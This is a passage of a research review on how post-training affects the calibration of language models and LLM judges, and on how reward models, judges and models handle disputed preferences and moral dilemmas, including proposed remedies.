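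There is some evidence that the effect carries over. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to models trained with RLHF or DPO and measured the probabilities the models assigned to the labels A to D. The models tended to put most of their probability on one label whether or not it was right, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 14% and 20%. The paper attributes this to preference collapse, in which a model trained on pairs of replies favours one reply by much more than people do. That is plausible, but instruction tuning could also teach a model to put most of its probability on one label.

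In other results too, calibration worsens somewhere between the base model and the finished assistant. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the wording of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of the base model. A gap measured with a single prompt may therefore be less informative about a chat model than about its base version.

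These tests measured how post-training changes label probabilities on exam questions, not how it changes the gap between two candidate replies. The effect on a judge choosing between two essays could be larger or smaller.

### Evidence from 2022 and 2023

The first results came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic base models much weaker than today's, the largest with 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the probabilities the larger models gave to each letter matched how often that answer was right, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. This match, called calibration, improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse, so even a base model's calibration depends on the format.

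In what they called a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models that had been through RLHF. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. That temperature shrinks a gap of 5 nats to 2, which lowers the model's confidence from 0.993 to 0.88. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, most of the miscalibration probably came from gaps that were too large by a roughly constant factor. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature couldn't fix.

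OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. It plots GPT-4's confidence in each label against accuracy on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The base model's points lie close to the line of perfect calibration, but the report states that post-training hurt calibration significantly.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's log-probabilities on three sets of factual questions. Adjusting the confidence of the chat version, Llama-2-70B-Chat, with a fitted temperature helped much less than in Anthropic's experiment. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.124 on trivia, from 0.266 to 0.189 on science questions, and from 0.405 to 0.361 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

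This looks like damage to the order of the confidences, but the way they measured confidence could also explain it. They estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. If all ten agree, the estimate is exactly 1, and no temperature can change a probability of 1. The true probabilities might have been 0.95 on one question and 0.9999 on another, and a temperature could have adjusted those by different amounts.

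The GPT-4 and Llama comparisons also can't show which stage of post-training worsened calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the stages separately on LLaMA-7B and attributed the harm to instruction tuning. ECE rose when they trained the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by a GPT model. It rose less when they used conversations written by volunteers, which were more varied. More passes through the data generally increased ECE. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca model afterwards caused no significant further increase, even after three passes.

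This seriously challenges the usual account, but the test used a mild form of RLHF. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The same paper's instruction-tuning results show that LoRA protects calibration. RLHF that changed all the weights might have harmed calibration more.

Nakkiran and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. They had expected this because instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as base training and DPO doesn't.

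The two results are compatible if the amount and variety of instruction data matter. Cross-entropy rewards calibration on new text that resembles the training text. But a model trained several times on the same prompt and reply can lower its loss by memorising the reply and giving it a probability near 1. That would explain why more passes through Alpaca harmed calibration more. Instruction tuning can therefore cause overconfidence if the data are narrow or repeated too often, whereas reward maximisation would cause it even with unlimited data.

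### Reward models that favour confident wording

Real reward models often favor answers that sound confident, unlike the neutral reward assumed so far. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each. In one test, the two replies were identical except for the stated confidence, which was 7 to 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even for replies that the benchmark marks as worse. When the better reply had the low number and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

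By the formula above, even a slight bias of this kind has a large effect. With a penalty of 0.1, an extra 0.3 reward for ending a reply with "Confidence: 9" instead of "Confidence: 2" adds 3 nats to the gap between those two endings, whether or not the reply is right.

Leng and colleagues then compared instruction-tuned models with versions they had trained further using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO generally improved accuracy, but it raised ECE and lowered AUROC, so it damaged both the scale and the order of the confidence that models state in their replies. The label gap could behave differently, since a model can write "Confidence: 9" after a verdict it gave with a probability of only 0.6.

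### Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning without a reward model. Instead, a program checks whether the final answer to a math problem is right, or whether code passes its tests, and rewards the model accordingly. This removes the reward model's bias toward confident wording, but still doesn't reward a model for being unsure.

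Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. On AIME 2024, a hard school competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its confidence varied much less between answers. The table shows before-and-after results for five mathematics benchmarks and, from a separate run, three coding benchmarks.

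| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7 → 90.4 | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.078 → 0.104 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5 → 42.5 | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.431 → 0.505 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 → 29.2 | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.483 → 0.556 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2 → 76.1 | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.255 → 0.277 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4 → 63.9 | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.315 → 0.370 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
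| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8 → 32.0 | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.478 → 0.522 | 0.634 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6 → 27.8 | 0.458 → 0.386 | 0.397 → 0.411 | 0.659 → 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2 → 94.4 | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.068 → 0.083 | 0.802 → 0.821 |

ECE fell on seven of the eight benchmarks because the model got more answers right, so more of its high confidence was justified. But overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose on every benchmark.

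The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. On AIME 2024, an average confidence above 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the reported ECE is 0.370, so the average confidence and ECE were probably calculated from different confidence measures. The overconfidence figures are also often larger than ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula, probably because they are averages over only the answers in the overconfident groups.

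AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell on four of the five mathematics benchmarks but rose on the fifth and on all three coding benchmarks. Some of the changes may be noise, since AIME has only 30 problems a year. Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards therefore seems to make models overconfident fairly reliably, but it doesn't always make their confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

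Ma and colleagues explain the sharpening with a proof that a model rewarded only for correctness ends up putting all its probability on a single correct solution. This conclusion is too strong, because any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward. But the reward doesn't preserve uncertainty either. On questions where the model can't determine which answer is right, it earns the most reward on average by always giving the most likely one. Ma and colleagues add that very wide gaps on the training questions are likely to persist on similar new questions, where the favoured answer may be wrong.

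### Training that restores calibration

One remedy, used by Xiao, Li and colleagues, is to replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over different answers. At the new optimum, the gap between two answers is the difference between their rewards, with no contribution from the reference model. In the earlier example, the gap would be 0.3 nats, or a preference probability of 0.57. In practice, they had to use a modified version that covers only answers resembling natural language. For Llama-2-7B, this version reduced the KL divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match. The method also assumes that the reward model accurately reflects people's preferences.

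Leng and colleagues correct the reward instead. In one method, they train the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good replies and low stated confidence on bad ones. With Llama3-8B, this cut ECE on school mathematics problems by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score during training:

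$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the reply without its confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is 0, a reply worth 1 earns 1.8 when it claims a confidence of 0.9 and only 0.2 when it claims 0.1. A reply worth −1 gets −1.8 with the high claim and −0.2 with the low one. Confidence therefore pays only on replies that score above average, although an above-average score is no guarantee that a reply is correct.

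Ma and colleagues show why, in training with checkable rewards, adding a calibration term to the reward for right answers tends to lower accuracy. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, a small change that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence. One method, RLCR, adds a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward. On AIME 2024, the ECE of that stated confidence was 0.224 with RLCR, compared with 0.515 with ordinary reinforcement learning, but accuracy was also lower, at 32.8% compared with 40.0%.

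Their own method, DCPO, avoids the conflict by having the model write its confidence after its answer and rewarding the two separately. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration affects only the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's other attempts at the question that were right. If six of eight attempts are right and the two components have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. On AIME 2024, DCPO reached 41.6% accuracy with an ECE of 0.188.

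DCPO makes a model's written confidence more reliable, but it isn't designed to fix the token probabilities behind the answer. Anyone using a judge trained this way should rely on its written confidence, because the likelihood gap between its labels might be as overconfident as before. Among the methods compared, CCGSPG does work with token probabilities. On AIME 2024, their AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.736 under ordinary reinforcement learning, but ECE was only slightly lower (0.337 compared with 0.370), and accuracy was about 4 points lower. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead rewards a model when agreement among its sampled answers is a good sign that they are correct, without using written confidence or label probabilities.

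The remedy closest to a judge's label gap is calibration-aware fine-tuning, from Xiao, Hou and colleagues. They train a finished assistant, since outsiders often can't access earlier versions, on multiple-choice questions from one field, using the cross-entropy loss on the correct label. A version for longer training also groups answers by confidence and adds a loss term that pulls each group's confidence towards its accuracy. Across several models, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, without a loss of performance.

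They also argue that a model can be perfectly calibrated up to some critical accuracy, but that fine-tuning it to be more accurate than that must make its calibration worse. This trade-off applies to the model's own probabilities. A separate correction applied afterwards can still bring confidence into line with accuracy without changing any verdicts, as resetting the confidences did for the invented judge earlier.

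Calibration-aware fine-tuning requires questions with known answers from the field where the model will be used. For a judge, these are pairs of replies where someone has already determined which is better.

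## Disputed preferences and value questions

Nobody can settle which answer to a disputed question is better, because informed people disagree. The evidence suggests that the likelihood gap between the answers mostly doesn't narrow enough to reflect this disagreement. Reward models and judge models often favour one answer about as firmly when people are divided as when they agree, and on moral dilemmas models give much more one-sided answers than groups of people do. However, few of these experiments measured the gap from token probabilities. Most asked the model repeatedly and counted its answers, or recorded a single choice, and these methods can miss changes in the gap.

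### Why people prefer different replies

In the most detailed study of everyday preferences, *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only the combined results.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four people compared each pair and either called it a tie or marked one reply as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five people per pair. Each person scored both replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing them directly, and the researchers treated a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

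One study called a pair of replies diverging if its annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, as do 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

More votes would resolve these disagreements if they were mostly slips. To check whether they were, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

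| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the reply | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
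| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one reply of 356 words and another of 53, and neither length is a mistake. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one model described itself while the other showed a command prompt. Only the last row of the table clearly involves something that one side of a disagreement may have missed. The percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, but most of these disagreements would remain however many votes were added.

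### Reward differences on divided pairs

The difference between a reward model's two scores works like a likelihood gap, though it doesn't come from token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They also tested two larger public reward models on MultiPref.

If reward models reflected disagreement, they would give divided pairs small reward differences. AUROC can measure this too, as the chance that a pair with strongly diverging votes has a smaller reward difference than a pair without them. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, so the size of the difference did not help identify divided pairs. With 500 pairs, of which perhaps 55 to 75 diverge strongly, the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these results are indistinguishable from 0.5. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 0.40, which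 is low enough to suggest that it gave slightly larger reward differences to divided pairs than to the others.

A small score difference between two replies can mean that people disagree about which is better, but it can also mean that they find the replies equally good. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on a preference, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Anyone who looked for controversy among the smallest differences would therefore mostly find ties. Because the model gives each reply only one score, it can't separately represent pairs that everyone finds about equal and pairs where half love the first reply and half love the second.

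On MultiPref, training on every vote instead of the majority's choice improved the scale of the model's gaps but left their order as poor as before. Such training should pull the two scores together on evenly split pairs and push them apart on agreed pairs. It lowered the average preference probability on agreed pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, or from roughly 1.3 nats to 0.7, and AUROC went from 0.458 to 0.438. The model became less confident in general without learning where people disagree.

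### Judges on divided pairs

The same study asked a model to judge pairs from both datasets, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark. The model could declare a tie, and the table shows how often it picked a winner instead.

| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
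| Strongly diverging | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, disagreement among people made no visible difference to the judge. On HelpSteer2, the judge picked a winner less often when people disagreed, as it should, but this effect disappeared on pairs with strong disagreement, where it should have been largest. The judge did identify many of the pairs that people found equal.

These are stated verdicts, which would look the same even if the label gap were much narrower on the divided pairs. So the experiment shows that the verdicts don't reveal disagreement, but it doesn't test whether the label gap does.

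It is also debatable whether a judge is wrong to name a winner when people are divided over two replies. Zhang and colleagues hold that an ideal judge would call such pairs ties, but a judge that has to predict the majority should pick a reply that 60% of people prefer. Their objection is more convincing when the judge repeatedly favors the same kind of reply. When people were divided between a reply that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both replies refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of the time.

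Ranking models with a judge can penalize a developer for a policy choice that people disagree about. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, there were 21 where some models complied and others refused. The benchmark's judge scored compliance higher every time, so a developer who had chosen a cautious policy would have lost on all 21.

### Moral dilemmas

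Researchers have also tested models on moral questions such as euthanasia, where disagreement matters more than it does about format. In an early survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models scenarios with two possible actions each. One action was clearly better in 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, while neither was clearly better in 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, as when a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die.

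The researchers sampled answers repeatedly, partly because some services didn't give access to token probabilities. They wrote each question in three styles and two orders, and drew ten answers for each version of an ambiguous scenario. Ten answers are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.97 from 0.9999.

Most models chose the sensible action in clear cases and split their answers in ambiguous ones, as one would hope. The exceptions were mainly the strongest models of the time. GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a few others split about 80 to 20 on average in the ambiguous scenarios, a gap of 1.4 nats. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had caused these leanings, which fits later findings about post-training.

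An average over question styles can also hide much wider gaps within the individual versions of a question. A model that always picks A in five of the six versions and always picks B in the sixth has an overall share of 0.83 for A, although each version alone would show near certainty. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reran the survey and found that changing the question type made answers to the ambiguous scenarios markedly less consistent.

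In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with the actual split among people, which the 2023 survey didn't do. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with an average of 32 readers' judgments on each. They asked each model about every dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with people's. This measure is also based on repeated samples.

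When readers nearly all agreed, the models' share of each verdict was close to the readers' share. The gap grew as readers became more divided, averaging about 0.34 for GPT models on dilemmas with a nearly even split. If readers split exactly 50 to 50, a gap of that size would mean a model gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Some of the gap is due to chance, since with this few judgments even a model that matched people's true share would differ from the observed share by about 0.1. Pooling the answers of several models only reduced the gap to about 0.3. In the most divided cases, models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

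The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every dilemma to stop models from recalling the original threads, but the readers had judged the original posts. Losing a detail in the rewriting could easily change the verdict in a borderline case, so part of the distance between the models' and readers' judgments may come from the rewriting.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked people and models, in the same words, which of two patients should get a single kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They put 14 such choices to eight models, 60 times each, and recorded the stated choices. People's answers went against the more popular choice 17.3% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for a model's repeated answers. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people used it in most scenarios, but models hardly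 ever did. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little.

One can object that this compares a crowd with an individual. A person with firm views would also give the same answer 60 times, and nobody would call that a fault. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or company would put its questions to one system repeatedly, so the system's answers would replace a crowd's. That is a good reason to care about the lack of variation, but it doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong.

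Their test on contested cases is more informative. They used scenarios that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, such as by weighing years of life gained against time spent waiting. In several of these, most models consistently chose the patient that most people had not chosen. When one patient was better off in every respect, models and people agreed.

A model's neutrality also depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions without a consensus, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. For the datasets with human votes, they kept questions on which no answer received more than 70% of the vote. Five models first answered the questions, with "debatable" as an option, then judged two short arguments, one for each side, with ties allowed. The researchers counted the models' stated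 choices over three runs. On every dataset, all five models were less neutral when comparing the arguments than when answering.

A model that gives balanced replies about a controversy as a chatbot may still show a wide likelihood gap as a judge. However, the judges were prompted to assess helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and they focused heavily on how well each side argued. A judge might pick the essay for vegetarianism because it is the better essay. That would be a reasonable verdict, but training another model on it would still reward one side of the dispute.

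Token probabilities are available for a few newer models. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B). They read the log-probabilities of the digits for seven models and drew 20 samples for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max were among the most certain, and their most likely answer was 1 or 7 in over 60% of dilemmas. Claude put an average probability of 0.98 on its most likely digit, but those digits were spread evenly over the scale. A model that puts 0.98 on the middle digit is confidently neutral, which a forced choice between A and B would hide. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the original model put more than 95% of its probability on one number for eight of nine political questions.

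These readings show that wide gaps are common on disputed questions. Measuring how much wider or narrower the gaps are on questions where people agree would require label probabilities and human votes on the same items.

### What a large gap could mean

Suppose a judge favours refusing to help the dying mother over helping her by 3 nats, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. This gap has at least three possible explanations. It may reflect learned information about what most people think, a stable disposition to answer this way, or some insight into what is right. These explanations predict different results, so each can be tested to some extent.

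If the likelihood gap reflects the model's confidence about which answer most people prefer, a wide gap isn't necessarily a mistake when people split 60 to 40. The model's answer should then match the majority as often as its confidence implies, and this should hold for disputed questions specifically. The answer should also change when the prompt names a population with different views, and the model should be able to say roughly how people would divide.

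The kidney results count against this reading, since the models often sided confidently with the minority on contested cases. Political surveys also count against it. The model in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gave the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of held-out political questions before the researchers had trained it on any of them. Its answers are therefore a poor guide to the views of a whole country.

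However, a model may be able to describe a split in opinion that its likelihood gap does not reflect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had a model answer 20 opinion questions as various people, 50 times for each combination of question and person. In 57 of the 100 combinations, all 50 answers were the same. Even when given a target of 30% for one option and 70% for the other, the model produced one option nearly every time. Asking a model for percentages, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does, is probably a better way to measure its knowledge of public opinion than reading the probability of its own answer.

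If the gap is read as a sign of a stable disposition, it shows how firmly the model favors one answer, whether or not anyone agrees. Researchers can test this by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict holds.

The best evidence is from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict. They used stated verdicts and repeated samples from four models. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when they asked the same question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. Verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time when the models had to explain themselves before the verdict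 or got their instructions in a different part of the prompt.

Even so, when a model gave the same verdict every time on the original story, it was less likely to change that verdict after an edit. The correlation between uncertainty and change ranged from 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model. A one-sided answer is therefore moderate evidence that a verdict will survive rewording. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever varied their answers to an unchanged prompt, and a model can give one verdict almost every time under one prompt and a different verdict under another.

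Wang and Koch found something similar with token probabilities. When they reworded a sample of their dilemmas twice, the most likely digit stayed the same for 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. But the ranking of dilemmas from most in favour of A to most in favour of B barely changed. So a model's general leaning seems more stable than the exact answer to which it gives nearly all its probability.

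Training can also change the size of the gap without changing the model's leaning much. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured confidence from the logits of the answer options after five sequences of post-training. With balanced training data, models could end up with similar leanings but substantially different confidence. When the models reasoned before answering, confidence stayed high regardless of the mix of values in the training data. In the sports experiment, fine-tuning a model only on team preferences made its lopsided answer probabilities on political questions more even. Because that training was unrelated to politics, the original gaps do not seem to have reflected deeply held political views.

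On questions of fact, researchers can test whether a wide likelihood gap shows insight into the right answer by checking whether answers with wide gaps are correct more often than answers with narrow ones. Disputed value questions have no answer key that both sides accept, so the evidence has to be indirect. Good judgment in cases that nearly everyone agrees on would help a little, but a model whose confidence is reliable about pedestrians may not be reliable about euthanasia. Reliability did not carry over for the commercial judge JEV, which was well calibrated on benchmarks but no better than chance at spotting fabrications without a reference text.

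Agreement among models could be another sign of reliable judgment if the models had reached their views independently. In the 2023 survey, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely on the ambiguous scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.75. None of them had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second group, mostly open models that had not been trained on human preferences. Similar training explains this pattern at least as well as shared insight does.

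A more promising test is whether good reasons move a model more than bad ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) nudged nine models towards the answer a benchmark marks as right (a helpful nudge) or away from it (a harmful one). On factual questions, the models responded 1.58 times as readily to helpful nudges as to harmful ones. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so they responded about equally to both. The ratio was no higher on moral questions where at least seven of the nine models had started with the same answer. Longer reflection didn't help either. GPT-4o followed harmful appeals to authority on moral questions about 10% of the time at first and 56% of the time when it could reason at length.

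Wang and Koch saw the same contrast between facts and values. On simple factual questions, arguments for a wrong answer had no effect on Qwen-3.7-Max. On the moral dilemmas, an argument for a position two steps away on the scale somewhat lowered the probability of the model's original answer, and 80% of the lost probability went to the position argued for. Being open to argument is often a virtue, so this does not prove that the model lacks insight. But its certainty about a dilemma clearly differs in kind from its certainty about a fact.

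The best-supported of the three readings is that a likelihood gap reflects a disposition that holds under small changes, though even this disposition often doesn't hold when the format changes. There is very little evidence that the gap reflects insight.

### What would count as an error

Whether the judge's 0.95 is a mistake depends partly on whether moral realism is true. Philosophers disagree about this view, which holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is right, a 60 to 40 split shows what people think but doesn't settle whether helping the mother is wrong. A judge that confidently sides with the minority could be correct, just as the early opponents of slavery were. On this view, the judge errs if it favours the wrong action, and it is overconfident if verdicts of this kind are right less than 95% of the time, but nobody can count how many are right.

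A realist can still object to the 0.95 without knowing the answer. Disagreement among well-informed, careful people is some evidence that the question is hard, and a judge with no special access to the truth should be less sure. Other realists would reply that much disagreement comes from self-interest or ignorance of the facts, and that this kind of disagreement needn't lower anyone's confidence. So realists may disagree about how wide the gap should be.

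Some people deny that moral questions have a single right answer. Relativists hold that a moral verdict is correct or incorrect by the standards of some person or community, so the judge errs if it misapplies those standards or applies one community's standards to another without saying so. Others think that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. On the simplest version of that view, a gap of 3 nats shows only how strongly the judge leans toward one answer, and calling it overconfident makes no more sense than calling a taste for coffee overconfident. The gap could still be a bad forecast of how people will vote.

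Much of the experimental work leans towards this second camp. Wang and Koch state that their dilemmas have no ground truth and that an answer reflects the priorities of whoever gives it, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva call correctness undefined in normative judgment. Dickerson and colleagues more cautiously say that there is often no single correct answer. Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question lacks a correct answer. The no-consensus benchmark includes questions of taste, which presumably have no correct answer, but also the question of whether parallel universes exist, which presumably has one that nobody knows. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about what belongs on such a list, giving the example of whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. They also point out that developers sometimes want a model to take a side, as with the drinking laws of a particular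 country.

An evaluator can measure some of a judge's mistakes without taking a side in metaethics, because they are mistakes on nearly any view. A judge makes one if it reverses its verdict when the options swap places, relies on a false belief about the mother's prognosis, or reports that most people agree with it when they don't. A moral realist would add that a judge could avoid all of these mistakes and still be confidently wrong.

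### Training models to predict disagreement

If one number can't separate a tie from a division, a reward model could produce more than one. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a whole distribution of scores for each reply. In their main version, the reward of a reply has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, where a large $\sigma$ means that people's opinions of it vary widely. The difference between two replies then follows

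$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

where $\rho$ allows for people giving similar replies similar scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and 1.5 or more as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' actual votes.

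For example, let the means differ by 0.4 in favour of reply A, with $\rho = 0$.

| Standard deviation of each reply | Significantly prefer A | Tie | Significantly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 58% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 18% | 19% |

A standard reward model would treat these two pairs alike. The new one predicts near indifference for the first pair and two opposed groups for the second. Pairs are ranked by how divisive they are, using the distance between the means minus a multiple of the two standard deviations. A lower result suggests more disagreement.

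For HelpSteer2, where people scored each reply separately, the researchers also trained a model to predict the share of people who would give each score from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
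| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The improvement is larger than chance would easily explain, and the version with means and deviations picked the preferred reply as accurately as the standard model. But an AUROC of 0.648 means that a strongly divided pair ranks as less divisive than one that isn't strongly divided about 35% of the time. The method is accurate enough to flag prompts for people to check, which is how the researchers found the refusals in WildBench, but not to identify disputed pairs on its own.

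Judges can learn to forecast disagreement too. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained two small judges to write down the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer reply B. They compared two ways of spending the same 50,000 votes. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge saw 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and learned to reproduce the share. In reinforcement learning, it saw 50,000 pairs with one vote each and earned a reward of

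$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability it wrote and $y$ is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. This is 1 minus the Brier score for that vote, so over many similar pairs the judge earns most by writing the true share.

The table compares these judges with the label probabilities of the same models before training. Distance is the root-mean-square difference from the vote share, and agreement is with the majority.

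| Method | Gemma-2-9B distance | Gemma-2-9B agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B distance | Qwen-2.5-7B agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 0.34 | 80.7% | 0.42 | 73.8% |
| Label probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.29 | 80.7% | 0.34 | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.31 | 83.1% | 0.34 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.28 | 87.1% | 0.30 | 85.8% |

The first row is the closest thing here to a direct test of the label gap against vote shares, and the gap matched them poorly. With ten votes per pair, sampling noise could give even a perfect judge a distance of up to 0.16, but not 0.34 or 0.42. Reinforcement learning worked best, probably because it trained the judge on ten times as many different pairs. It also raised the rate at which Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders from 65% to 90%.

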